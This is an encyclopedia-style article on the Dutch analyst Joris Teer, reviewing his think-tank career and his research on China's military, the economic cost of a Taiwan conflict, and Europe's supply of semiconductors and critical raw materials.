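# Joris Teer: career and research at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and after

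## Education, posts and areas of research

Joris Teer is a Dutch analyst of China and of economic security, which concerns how states protect their supplies, technology and industry against disruption or pressure from other states. He leads the work on economic security and technology at the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), an autonomous EU agency that analyses foreign and security policy. Until April 2024 he worked at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank that does research for governments and companies. HCSS (2020) reports that it was founded in 2007 and by 2020 had more than 25 researchers, who advised organisations including the European Commission and NATO. Most of Teer's research is about China's armed forces and the cost of a war over Taiwan, Europe's supply of semiconductors, or China's export controls on raw materials.

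Economic security is a fairly new heading in EU policy. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, begins its table of EU measures with a European Commission strategy of June 2023. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation that allows the EU to respond to economic coercion by another country, followed that December. The European Policy Centre's *Economic security at a glance* also uses the term less defensively, to include strategic positions in international value chains that give a state leverage over others, and even the ability to hold back another country's production. Political scientists call it weaponised interdependence when a state uses its control of an important point in a trade, finance or technology network to put pressure on the states that depend on it.

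Teer repeatedly uses two examples in his work, critical raw materials and the Dutch company ASML. Critical raw materials, such as gallium, germanium and rare earths, are those that industry needs and few countries supply. China dominates the production of many of them. ASML builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon and which chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. Governments exploit these dependencies through export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods or technologies abroad or require a government licence for it. HCSS's annual report on 2023 described the rapid succession of controls that year. From 1 August, Chinese exporters needed a licence for gallium and germanium. From 1 September, the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's second-newest generation of machines. In October, the United States blocked more ASML systems, and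 China responded with controls on graphite.

### Education and early work

Teer earned an honours BA in liberal arts and sciences from Amsterdam University College, then a dual master's degree in international affairs from Peking University and the London School of Economics. He concentrated on China's politics and foreign policy in Beijing. According to his EUISS profile, he studied the international relations of the Middle East, crisis decision-making and political Islam in London.

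He also worked in Beijing as an assistant researcher at the International Institute of Green Finance, where he wrote a report on sustainable finance in Asia in partnership with the Dutch bank ING, according to *Joris Teer*, an early author profile on the Clingendael Spectator website. The Spectator is the magazine of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch institute for international relations. The profile also lists his Mandarin as upper-intermediate and describes him as the founder of Teer Strategy, a firm that analysed political risk for businesses and helped them develop strategy by building scenarios.

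The profile probably dates from the spring of 2020. It accompanies *Unequal Love*, a Clingendael Spectator article on China and Iran in which Teer discussed a speech that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, gave on 22 March, early in the coronavirus pandemic. Teer argued that Iran still looked to China for help but that China's commitment had faded. The article drew on both halves of his master's degree, but his work since then has dealt much less with the Middle East.

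Teer described how he came to the field in an interview with David Mendelsohn for the magazine of JASON, a Dutch organisation by and for young professionals. The interview marked his inclusion, which HCSS announced, in a list of 35 people under 35 who work on peace and security. He said that an interest in how Dutch politics affects Dutch society led him to study political science and international relations in Amsterdam. A summer school on Asia for honours students then persuaded him to concentrate on the rise of China. He had lived in Beijing and Shanghai, and he advised newcomers to find a comparable way to stand out because jobs in the field are scarce.

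He also said that he had been studying the effect of clashes between states on Dutch and European economic security since his first year at university. His Clingendael Spectator profile, however, lists his interests as the risks and opportunities for European business in China, China's relations with the Middle East, and Chinese public diplomacy and soft power. Economic security may well have interested him from the beginning, but it seems to have become the centre of his work only at HCSS.

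### The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies

HCSS gives the date Teer left but not the date he joined. The earliest dated evidence of his work there is a podcast he recorded on 20 May 2021 with David Rennie, then Beijing bureau chief of *The Economist*, on whether European business still had a future in Xi Jinping's China. HCSS published it on 7 June and called Teer one of its strategic analysts. At about the same time, he joined a delegation of young security analysts who met Prime Minister Mark Rutte to offer ideas for a NATO summit on 14 June. The notice of that meeting gives no year, but the foreign and defence ministers, Kaag and Bijleveld-Schouten (2021), reported on the summit to the Dutch Senate in June 2021 in *Verslag van de NAVO Top van 14 juni 2021*. Teer had therefore joined HCSS by May 2021, at most about a year after the probable date of the Teer Strategy profile.

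According to HCSS, Teer spoke to Rutte about the role of new technologies in China's military modernisation, European policy on technology exports and the screening of foreign investment, and the EU's new dependence on China as a result of the energy transition. Nearly everything he has published since is about one of these subjects.

Teer's title at HCSS was strategic foresight and China analyst. Strategic foresight is the structured study of possible futures, through scenarios, trend analysis and expert surveys, to prepare decisions. HCSS did this mainly through the Strategic Monitor, a research programme that it and the Clingendael Institute carry out for the Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence. According to HCSS's *Strategic Monitor 2020-2021*, the two institutes follow trends in the international order and assess the risks to Dutch national security. The ministries commission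 the work, but the authors alone are responsible for its contents.

HCSS says that Teer's contributions to the Monitor dealt with geoeconomics and strategic technologies. They probably appeared in editions after March 2021, since that month's edition, *Geopolitical Genesis* (Thompson, Pronk and van Manen, 2021), does not list him among its three authors or eight other contributors. It still gives an idea of the kind of report he worked on. It describes broad trends up to 2030, then assesses major powers, middle powers and non-state actors, and finally recommends to the government, among other things, a more assertive and united European line towards China.

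Teer gave his fullest account of the purpose of strategic analysis in his interview with Mendelsohn. The interview is undated, but he spoke of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as past and of China's zero-covid policy as still in force, so it dates from the second half of 2022. He said a strategic analyst helps politicians work out which shocks may come, when they are likely and how to prepare for them. He thought this mattered most for less well-off people, because they are the first to feel the effects of an energy crisis or a broken supply chain.

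Mendelsohn raised an objection from George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that political leaders already have the knowledge but their incentives lead them to ignore it. Teer conceded that there was probably some truth in this. He gave the example of Pelosi's visit, which was popular in the United States but which he suspected may have done little to deter China from attacking Taiwan. This was a substantial concession from someone whose job is to inform politicians, and he did not say how an analyst might get round the problem.

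He also explained that HCSS tries to assess an event's likelihood separately from its impact. He gave a clash between the United States and China over Taiwan, the South China Sea or the East China Sea as an example of a less likely event with very large consequences. He considered hard economic competition likely. He said Beijing would respond "at some point" to American efforts to hold back its chip industry, perhaps by using its control over critical raw materials. Chinese licensing rules for gallium and germanium took effect less than a year later. Teer had made the forecast cautiously and without a date, but he had named both the motive and the instrument.

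HCSS Boardroom was for companies, and HCSS describes it as an initiative of Teer and Han ten Broeke, its director of political affairs. Ten Broeke had earlier given talks on geopolitical risk, during the crisis over Ukraine, under the name "HCSS Global Board Room". HCSS reported that two of them were for VNO-NCW, the largest employers' organisation in the Netherlands. The new version started in January 2023 and opened formally on 6 April. At the opening, Teer and Ten Broeke gave a masterclass on where relations with China might break down, above all in semiconductors and raw materials, and Liesje Schreinemacher, the minister for foreign trade and development cooperation, answered questions afterwards.

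Boardroom sold two main services. In the masterclasses, analysts briefed directors and supervisory boards; the one that Teer taught with Ten Broeke covered Russian gas, Taiwanese chips and Chinese raw materials. The other service was what HCSS called geopolitical due diligence, a stress test in which a company takes several risk scenarios and works out what each would mean for its own operations. In the first year, according to Ten Broeke's account in the HCSS annual report, the projects included:

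- the geopolitical risks of a large infrastructure project in South America;
- strategies for dealing with military threats to business operations in Taiwan;
- a comparison of places in the Indo-Pacific to which companies could move production from China.

HCSS also ran paid exercises for boards and supply-chain managers, based on the Taiwan crisis scenarios from its policy research. This gave HCSS a commercial interest in the risks Teer wrote about, which readers of his warnings may want to bear in mind, although the public reports set out their evidence and can be judged on it. HCSS still offered the exercises, called Boardroom, in 2026, after Teer had left.

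Teer also coordinated HCSS's Europe in the Indo-Pacific Hub, where his research covered China's military rise and maritime defence. He sat on the peace and security committee of the Advisory Council on International Affairs, an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy. HCSS describes him as a current member and EUISS as a former one, so his membership has ended, but neither says when.

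Teer led the team that developed the Taiwan crisis scenarios for the House of Representatives' committee on foreign trade. He and his colleague Mattia Bertolini also wrote a position paper on chips and critical raw materials for the House foreign affairs committee's round table on China on 24 November 2022. According to HCSS, Bertolini briefed the members that afternoon.

By then he also appeared regularly in the Dutch media. In December 2022 he told the television programme *Nieuwsuur* that the wave of coronavirus infections in China was an economic disaster as well as a humanitarian one (HCSS, *Joris Teer*, 2022).

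### Brussels and the EU Institute for Security Studies

Teer started at EUISS in Brussels on 15 April 2024. HCSS gave his new title as Associate Analyst in Economic Security and Technology, and EUISS has since described him as the Research Analyst leading that portfolio. He continued to work on the same subject, but EUISS writes for EU policymakers, whereas at HCSS he had written mainly for Dutch ministries, parliament and companies.

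One of Teer's first pieces at the EUISS was a plan for how Europe could strengthen deterrence and so help prevent a war in East Asia. It appeared in *Ten ideas for the new team* (Everts and Zorić, 2024), a collection of proposals for the EU leaders who were to take office that autumn. In July 2025, he and Giuseppe Spatafora argued in a brief that higher European defence spending could set off a boom in dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. The EUISS lists the brief under *Economic security*.

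On behalf of EUISS, he is also a senior advisor to the Chips Diplomacy Support Initiative (CHIPDIPLO), an 18-month project of four European think tanks, co-funded by the EU. It aims to help shape a European foreign policy on semiconductors through research and through meetings between think tanks and industry. His profile on the website of Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, lists two policy papers on semiconductors under his name, from September and December 2025.

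He is also writing a doctorate part-time at the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS) of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, according to the centre's page *Joris Teer*. His subject is what the growing use of weaponised interdependence by both China and the United States means for the EU. This differs from most of his policy reports, which treat the United States as a partner, if a difficult one, and China as the source of the pressure.

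His public statements have become more urgent in these years. In the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, he warned that the EU must unite on re-industrialisation and economic security or risk having to take sides in the technology war between the United States and China. EUISS quoted him as arguing that there can be no democracy, economic development or social protection "without peace, security and capacity to defend our societies from war". The earlier Clingendael Spectator profile had given equal weight to the opportunities that China offered European business.

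EUISS was still promoting Teer's research around the time of the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, when it drew attention to press coverage of his long paper on China's raw-material controls. In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published his report on the same subject, *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (2026). Publication by the Council does not in itself mean that he holds a post there.

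## China's armed forces and the cost of a war over Taiwan

Teer studied China's armed forces before raw materials became his main subject. In November 2021 HCSS published *China's Military Rise and the Implications for European Security*, which he wrote with Tim Sweijs, Paul van Hooft, Lotje Boswinkel, Juliëtte Eijkelkamp and Jack Thompson. They examined what China's military could do beyond the Western Pacific, above all in the Indian Ocean, and what that would mean for Europe. Most analysts at the time concentrated on the waters close to China's coast.

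According to HCSS's reader's guide, Teer co-wrote four of the six chapters. He worked with Eijkelkamp and van Hooft on China's military capabilities and the resources that sustain them, and with Sweijs and Thompson on the overall assessment and the consequences for Europe.

### Comparing China with earlier great powers

Boswinkel, Sweijs and van Hooft studied why earlier rising powers had extended their military reach beyond their own region, and found four motives: security, access to resources, pressure from domestic interest groups, and prestige. Teer, Sweijs and Thompson (2021) then applied this list to China in *An Assessment of China's Military Rise*. They wrote that China showed all four motives, but admitted in the same chapter that they could not fully assess the domestic groups. In the executive summary, they more carefully claimed only three.

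Teer, Sweijs and Thompson also compared China with earlier powers by scoring six kinds of capability from one to five: forces that can fight far from home, the infrastructure to supply and repair them, overseas bases, alliances, arms exports, and operational experience. Their example of a one was China in 1996, which had no allies or overseas bases and could not keep American warships away from its coast during a crisis over Taiwan. The United States in the 1990s came closest to a five. A country that scores two for operations outside its own region can defeat one or two small powers there, but cannot keep up the effort for long. One that scores four can win decisively against small, medium and large powers and influence events in two outside regions.

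The main scores were as follows, with a range where the authors were unsure:

| Capability | 1996 | 2021 | 2035 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of the near seas | 1 | 4 | 4–5 |
| Operations in the far seas | 1 | 2 | 3–4 |
| Overseas bases | 1 | 2 | 2–4 |
| Infrastructure | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Alliances | 1 | 1 | 1–4 |
| Arms exports | 1 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Operational experience | 1 | 2 | 2–5 |

The near-seas score covers the defence of the mainland and of China's claims in the East and South China Seas. It excludes the conquest of Taiwan, so a score of four does not mean that China could take the island. However, the authors thought China probably had a military advantage over the United States in the Taiwan Strait.

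They expected China to have five or six aircraft carriers by 2035, up from two in 2021, and a second or even third overseas base after Djibouti. China could then intimidate small and medium-sized states in the Indian Ocean, the Middle East and Africa, but might not match the United States there. They were less sure that China would catch up in carrier-based fighter aircraft, and its forces had not fought a war since 1979. They warned that an ageing population and slower growth would hold back the far-seas fleet most, because carriers cost much more than missiles.

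Some of these forecasts are very imprecise. The ranges of one to four for alliances and two to five for experience cover most of the scale. The executive summary also gives China a four for the far seas in 2035, while the chapter gives it three to four. The scores are a convenient shorthand for judgements rather than measurements.

In March 2026 Clingendael published *China's World Class Military 2049*, which uses three scenarios up to 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, instead of the 2021 study's scores up to 2035. It found that China had prioritised the forces it needs in the Taiwan Strait and the wider Western Pacific, which fits the gap between near and far seas in the 2021 scores. The studies differ more on timing, since Teer and colleagues reported that Chinese policymakers expected to have a world-class military by 2027, whereas Clingendael links that ambition to 2049.

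### A Dutch cabinet and a war over Taiwan

A few weeks before the report came out, Teer and Sweijs had written about a war close to China's coast in *If China Attacks Taiwan, What Will Europe Do?* They imagined Prime Minister Mark Rutte calling his cabinet together at 2:30 a.m. on 10 April 2024. The Diplomat, an online magazine about Asia, published the piece on 28 October 2021. HCSS also published the full text, an extended version of an article in the Dutch newspaper *NRC*.

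In the scenario, China attacks Taiwan and President Biden sends the US Seventh Fleet. The United States asks a British carrier group to block the Malacca Strait, which would cut off much of China's oil and trade. A Dutch frigate, the *Evertsen*, is sailing with the British, as it really did in 2021. If the Dutch take part, China may treat the blockade as an act of war, launch cyberattacks on European ports and stop supplying rare earths. If they refuse, the United States may reconsider its promise to defend Europe, and Russia may take advantage.

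In the last chapter of the HCSS report, *The Consequences and Implications for European Security and Policy*, Teer, Sweijs and Thompson (2021) described the same choice without telling governments which option to choose. They wanted the Netherlands to discuss its answer with France and Germany well before a crisis, to avoid another split like the one over Iraq in 2003. They also recommended finding out where China depended on Europe, for instance in lithography, so that European leaders had something to threaten with. Teer's later plan for economic deterrence starts from the same idea.

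The choice may be less stark than the article suggests, because Europe could help the United States without sending ships, by taking over more of its own defence. Teer, Sweijs and Thompson raised this possibility themselves, and Rupert Schulenburg, also in The Diplomat, called it the best way for Europe to support American strategy in the region. Teer and Sweijs also advised Europe to strengthen its defences against Russia while trying to ease tensions with it. That advice aged badly, as Russia invaded Ukraine four months later.

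### The Cost of Conflict

By 2024 Teer no longer treated European warships as a serious option. In *The cost of conflict*, Teer, Ellison and de Ruijter (2024) wrote that the Dutch, German, French and British governments could not credibly deter China by military means and needed their forces closer to home. They wrote the report for the foreign trade committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, which had asked how a military conflict around Taiwan would affect the Dutch and European economies. The Dutch version, *De prijs van conflict*, is dated February 2024, and the English translation followed in March.

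HCSS analysts of defence, energy, semiconductors and raw materials devised three "crisis storylines" at an internal workshop and checked them in interviews with outside experts:

- **On-and-off blockade, 2025.** After a visit by members of the US Congress, China surrounds Taiwan for a week, withdraws for six days and then returns. Its coast guard stops ships for "customs" checks, but China avoids open conflict.
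- **Semi-permanent blockade, 2026.** The same kind of visit leads to a blockade of more than four weeks. China first stops weapons, then closes the airspace and restricts fuel and food. The United States blocks Chinese ships in the Malacca Strait.
- **Invasion, 2029.** China bombards Taiwan and attacks American forces in the region. Taiwan and its partners repel the landing within a week, but the siege and the fighting at sea go on for six months.

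An invasion would require months of visible preparation, but China could begin either kind of blockade within hours, probably without clear warning. This makes the milder scenarios harder for companies to deal with than they first appear.

The damage from the 2026 blockade would spread to medical equipment, for example. Taiwan imports about 97 per cent of its energy and receives almost all its fuel by sea. As supplies run down, the government reserves them for vital services, and the chip factories stop. The silicon wafers in production become useless, and engineers fear that a restart will take at least a month. Samsung lost more than $270 million when a winter storm closed its Texas factory for about that long. Finished chips cannot leave Taiwan either, because exporters send them by air.

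Pacemakers, ventilators and MRI scanners use many legacy semiconductors, which are made with older processes. Taiwan produces 36 per cent of the world's older logic chips, which process data, and 92 per cent of the most advanced ones. An equipment maker could not easily switch supplier, since regulators may require it to prove again that a device is safe with a different chip. South Korea's large memory-chip industry would be of little help, because memory chips cannot replace logic chips. New factories take years to build. The two that TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, was planning in Arizona would cost $40 billion and provide less than 5 per cent of its capacity.

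Without Taiwan's chips, manufacturers would finish fewer scanners and ventilators. Teer and colleagues pointed out that the chip shortage of 2020–2023 had already delayed medical equipment, and they expected much worse if Taiwan's exports stopped. This is plausible, but they did not estimate how many fewer devices would be made or how soon hospitals would be affected. The medical industry also needs far fewer chips than phone and computer makers do, so governments might be able to protect it by giving it priority.

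The report's best-known figures come from other organisations. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a year-long war would reduce global GDP by 10.2 per cent, about twice the effect of the 2008 financial crisis. It estimated that a year-long blockade would reduce global GDP by 5 per cent. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated the cost of a blockade at more than $2 trillion.

These figures measure different things. Bloomberg included sanctions and financial market shocks, while Rhodium left out international responses. They also cover a full year, whereas most of the storylines are much shorter, and they describe the world economy rather than the Dutch one. For the Netherlands, Teer and colleagues mainly looked at company sales. ASML earned 38 per cent of its 2022 revenue in Taiwan and 85 per cent in East Asia as a whole. The Dutch chipmaker NXP earned just over half of its revenue in the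 region. How much ASML would lose is uncertain because, as Teer and colleagues noted, the United States and Europe would probably rush to order its machines to replace the lost factories.

A bigger limitation is that, at the committee's request, the authors left out possible Russian action against NATO and most of the effects of sanctions between China and the West. They thought such sanctions likely, so their storylines probably understate the damage. They also made a small slip, giving the share of world trade that passes through the East China Sea as 21 per cent in one chapter and 31 per cent in the summary.

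The two blockade storylines were explicitly presented as stress tests, not predictions, so the fact that their dates have passed does not count against them. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 tested in practice the more general argument that a blocked sea route can hurt economies far away. It cut off oil, gas, fertiliser and industrial chemicals, and the International Monetary Fund warned of a possible global recession. *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage than Strait of Hormuz disruption* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House, argued that Europe should respond to the closure by preparing for a crisis over Taiwan as well.

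Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, cited the storylines in *Safer Together*, his report to the president of the European Commission on European preparedness. In the passage HCSS quotes, he warned that even Chinese pressure short of war could have a "staggering" effect on Europe, and urged the EU to help prevent such a crisis as well as prepare for one.

### Preventing war in East Asia

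*The Cost of Conflict* recommended economic deterrence only in outline. At the EUISS, Teer (2024) developed it into a plan for the EU in *Preventing war in East Asia*. The paper came out in July, and Teer credited officials from the EU institutions and member states who had attended a meeting on 21 June with helping to improve it.

The plan depends on a distinction between two kinds of deterrence. In deterrence by denial, a defender convinces an attacker that it cannot win, or at least not quickly. Teer left this mostly to the United States and its Asian allies, since he thought France was the only EU country whose navy could make a meaningful contribution. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens costs that make even a successful attack unattractive. This was where he thought the EU could help. He proposed four steps:

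1. EU leaders agree on a plan to help deter a war in East Asia.
2. The European Commission works out which European goods and services China needs, and secretly prepares sanctions of different severity.
3. The EU tests how a war would affect its own industries, then reduces its most dangerous dependencies in medicine, semiconductors, defence and telecommunications.
4. The EU convinces China's leaders that it will cut off trade if they cross its red lines.

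ASML is Teer's best example of European leverage. Its machines need servicing and spare parts throughout their working lives, so a ban on supplying these could hurt Chinese factories that already own the machines. He wanted the EU to respond in proportion, with narrower sanctions for an on-and-off blockade than for an invasion. He also wanted European leaders to tell Beijing in detail, at moments of high tension, what costs it would face. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU threatened "massive consequences" but did not tell Moscow exactly which measures it had prepared.

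That precedent is not encouraging, because Russia invaded anyway, though more detail might have made the threat more convincing. Beijing would also have good reason to doubt that Europe would carry out such a threat. China mines or refines more than half of the world's supply of 19 of the 34 materials that the EU considers critical, and many member states depend on it for medicines such as antibiotics. CSDS, the research centre in Brussels where Teer is writing his doctorate, organised a Taiwan crisis exercise around Europe's economic exposure to China, its divided institutions and its dependence on the United States (CSDS, 2025). In the exercise, Russia put military pressure on Europe at the same time, which would make it even harder for governments to agree on costly sanctions.

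Teer had answers to part of this. He argued that the credibility of the threat depended as much on Europe's weaknesses as on China's, so his plan includes de-risking, or reducing dependence on a supplier without ending trade with it. Even secret preparation could help to show resolve, because Beijing would learn that the EU was serious if the sanctions plans leaked. His most persuasive point is that Europe might have little choice. He expected even a blockade to set off a spiral of sanctions, with strong moral and American pressure on the EU to join in. On this view, the EU would mostly be warning China about sanctions that were going to happen anyway.

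Teer's case for European leverage was weaker. He acknowledged that nobody fully knew where China depended on Europe, and that one of the most careful studies had covered only twelve cases for lack of money. He could therefore show that ASML mattered, but not that Europe had enough other leverage to change a decision about war. China is also trying to replace foreign technology, while de-risking in Europe will take years. A war would be enormously costly for China in any case, and Bloomberg estimated that its GDP would fall by 16.7 per cent. If Xi Jinping were prepared to accept that, a European threat might make little difference. A threat seems more likely to work in the case of a limited blockade, where Beijing would be trying to keep the costs down.

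Others have since argued that Europe should do more than threaten sanctions. In *The Taiwan test*, a paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations, Huang (2025) recommended European defence cooperation to help Taiwan defend itself. This would give Europe a part in deterrence by denial, which Teer had left almost entirely to the United States.

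## Europe's supply of semiconductors

*The Cost of Conflict*, by Teer and his co-authors, examines what would happen if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving. About a year and a half earlier, in a report for the Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence, he and Mattia Bertolini had examined the raw materials that chipmakers need. The summary of that report came out in October 2022 and the full version in April 2023.

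### Raw materials for chips

*Reaching breaking point* (Teer and Bertolini, 2022) described the chip industry as a fragile balance. The United States and its partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, dominate the design and production of chips. China and Russia supply many of the materials that go into them, so each side can hurt the other.

Before raw materials reach a chip factory, companies mine and refine them, then process them into wafers, chemicals and machine parts. Silicon is the most basic material. Suppliers turn it into wafers, and chipmakers print circuits on the wafers and cut them into chips. Gallium suits chips that must switch quickly, withstand high voltages and carry away heat. Manufacturers mix germanium with silicon for some high-speed chips, including those in cars. Cobalt improves the copper circuits in the newest chips, palladium helps their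 metal layers stick together, and the 17 rare earths have various specialised uses.

Teer and Bertolini considered the supply of all six materials to be at risk. In 2020 China produced 97 per cent of the world's gallium, 69 per cent of its silicon, 68 per cent of its germanium and 58 per cent of its rare earths. Russia produced 43 per cent of the palladium. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined 69 per cent of the cobalt, but Chinese companies owned most of the mines and refined the metal in China. New suppliers would be slow to appear because a mine takes seven to 20 years to go from early exploration to full production. All the materials except palladium are also used in green technologies such as solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars, so chipmakers must compete with a growing industry for them.

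The title refers to the point at which tensions between states become so severe that they stop supplying each other with vital resources. Europe and Russia reached that point in 2022. Russia cut its gas deliveries to a quarter of their 2019 level and stopped exporting neon, a gas that chipmakes use. Fighting disrupted neon production in Ukraine, and European sanctions briefly disrupted the palladium trade. Teer and Bertolini concluded that an embargo, a war or sanctions could interrupt other supplies in the same way. They identified eight threats from this comparison and added two from data on prices, demand and China's Covid lockdowns.

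### The 2022 expert survey

To rank the ten threats, Teer and Bertolini (2022), in *Survey outcome*, questioned 49 experts in May and June 2022. For each threat, the experts gave three scores from zero to ten: how likely it was within five years, how likely it was within ten, and how badly it would affect the supply of chips to the EU. They could skip questions outside their expertise. Teer and Bertolini then multiplied probability by impact. The average scores were as follows:

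| Threat | Probability, 5 years | Probability, 10 years | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage caused by rising demand | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Unrest or civil war in the DR Congo or on its export routes | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Chinese embargo on gallium, germanium, cobalt and rare earths | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Russian palladium embargo | 5.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan | 4.3 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
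| Stricter EU and US environmental and social rules | 5.1 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Lockdowns or work stoppages in China | 5.5 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| War in the South China Sea | 3.4 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| War in the East China Sea | 3.2 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| US blockade of China's oil and gas imports | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.4 |

Over a ten-year horizon, the experts were far more worried about a shortage caused by rising demand from the energy transition than about a Chinese embargo or an attack on Taiwan, which ranked almost equally.

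Teer and Bertolini treated any average above five as a probability of more than 50 per cent, and so reported that China would more likely than not blockade or invade Taiwan before 2032. The answers cannot support so strong a claim, because the scale ran from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely" and did not ask for percentages. The specialists on China, Japan and East Asia also rated an attack on Taiwan over ten years at only 4.8, which is below five.

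The scores for lockdowns and work stoppages in China fell slightly between the five-year and ten-year questions, although anything that happens within five years also happens within ten. One expert gave an eight for five years and a three for ten. Some respondents probably took the ten-year question to mean only the years after 2027, in which case the ten-year scores for other threats may be too low as well.

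HCSS was also partly surveying itself, since seven of the 29 respondents who agreed to be named belonged to HCSS, and four of those had contributed to the report. But Teer and Bertolini published every individual answer, so readers can check the averages and look for such problems themselves.

The authors chose a plausible threat, but the experts underestimated how soon China would act. They thought an embargo less likely than not before 2027, but China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. It later banned gallium exports to the United States, according to *Beyond Rare Earths*, a brief from the American think tank CSIS.

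### The action plan

Teer and Bertolini doubted that Europe's existing plans for new mines, recycling and stockpiles would deliver enough before the risks materialised. They advised the Netherlands and the EU to:

- put security of supply first, by basing the Dutch raw-materials strategy on a worst case and running stress tests;
- accept that the rivalry between the United States and China will probably disrupt supplies, and ask for more in return for joining American restrictions;
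- work with other advanced democracies and with raw-material producers that are not rivals, and use the democracies' strength in chips to deter China and Russia;
- gain more influence over those democratic partners by expanding Europe's share of the chip industry, and invest in raw materials first in Canada and Australia;
- reduce dependence on China and Russia more generally, with a Dutch National Security Council to direct the work.

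These recommendations are in some tension with the rest of the analysis. Teer and Bertolini wanted to use the democracies' control over chip technology as a deterrent, but they also wrote that American restrictions on that technology gave China more reason to withhold raw materials. Actually cutting off chip machines might provoke the embargo that the threat was meant to prevent. Governments would have to make the threat without carrying it out, which is difficult when the restrictions are already growing.

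Teer and Bertolini (2023) kept 1 September 2022 as the research cut-off date for the full version, so it does not cover the seven months before publication. HCSS issued a revised file of the summary in February 2024. The file is still dated October 2022, lists no changes and gives the same account of the materials, the threats and the survey, so it is unclear what HCSS revised.

### Autonomy or indispensability

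After moving to the EUISS, Teer took up the broader question of what Europe's chip policy should try to achieve. He wrote *Autonomy or Indispensability?* with Riccardo Bosticco and Antonio Calcara, both of CSDS, as part of the CHIPDIPLO project. Institut Montaigne published it in December 2025.

Autonomy would mean Europe could get the chips it needs without relying on others, mainly by making far more of them at home. Indispensability would mean Europe held technologies that other countries could not do without, so they would hesitate to cut off its supplies. The best example is ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips.

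The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed for autonomy in production, with a target of 20 per cent of the world's chips by 2030. A coalition of all 27 member states has since called the target unrealistic. Teer, Bosticco and Calcara added that more factories would not be enough, because Europe would still depend on others for memory chips, raw materials and packaging, the stage at which companies enclose and connect finished chips.

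They put the choice to 50 people at a workshop on 26 June 2025, organised with Brainport Development, the development agency for the Eindhoven region. Of the 50, 32 came from the chip industry, research organisations and regional development bodies. The workshop followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, discuss the combined results and then answer again. Participants compared four scenarios for 2035:

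- **European Semiconductor Fortress.** Europe reproduces the whole supply chain at home.
- **Fortified Critical Sectors.** Europe guarantees five years' supply for vital sectors such as defence, health care and energy.
- **Allied Autonomy, European Indispensability.** Europe concentrates on its strengths, while it and its partners move the production they depend on out of China.
- **Continent of Choke Points.** Europe protects a few key technologies and leaves most production to others.

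After the discussion, 32 participants scored the scenarios from one to ten:

| Scenario | Europe's share of chip production | Achievable | Desirable | Protection in a crisis | Ability to deter one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress | 20% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Critical Sectors | 10% | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Allied Autonomy | 6% | 7.3 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Choke Points | 4% | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

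Participants clearly preferred Allied Autonomy, although they expected the Fortress to protect Europe better. They thought the Fortress was almost impossible to build and would produce "hollow champions", companies that survive on subsidies but cannot compete. For Allied Autonomy, they favoured tariffs and purchasing rules that steer buyers towards suppliers in partner countries. They wanted subsidies mainly where China has a near-monopoly, above all in raw materials. They also wanted Europe to keep some technologies that the United States needs, in case Washington used its own controls against Europe.

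The scores for deterrence give little support to Teer's earlier plan to help prevent a war over Taiwan by economic means. Even under Allied Autonomy, participants gave Europe only 3.2 out of ten for its ability to deter China from starting such a war. They rated its ability to deter a Chinese export embargo slightly higher, at 4.5. When the *Financial Times* cited the paper, EUISS drew attention to a passage about deterring boycotts and "perhaps even military adventurism". The participants had much less confidence in such deterrence than the quotation suggests.

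ASML's position also gives Europe less power over China than its monopoly implies. The Dutch government has withheld a licence for EUV exports to China since 2019, so Europe cannot threaten to stop them. It can still threaten to withhold older machines, and the parts and servicing that Teer had named in his deterrence plan.

The design of the scenarios favoured indispensability. A Chinese competitor breaks ASML's monopoly by 2034 in the Fortress and Critical Sectors scenarios, while ASML keeps it in the other two. Participants who disliked losing ASML's lead therefore had to rate home production lower too. They did expect a Fortress policy to draw money away from lithography, but China's progress depends on much more than European policy.

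Most of the views in the paper are the participants', but Teer and his co-authors adopted the main conclusion, and in the summary they call Allied Autonomy Europe's only viable strategy. In the section on limitations, however, they wrote that Europe and its partners were nowhere near on track to move the bottlenecks out of China, and that Choke Points remained a likely outcome. They also acknowledged that companies that buy chips, such as makers of cars and medical equipment, had not taken part and might have cared more about guaranteed supply. Several participants from the chip industry, which is itself a buyer of raw materials, wanted stockpiles of those materials that would last years.

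In line with the workshop's general preference, Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026) also recommended that the EU pursue indispensability rather than self-sufficiency when it revises the Chips Act.

### The 2026 risk survey

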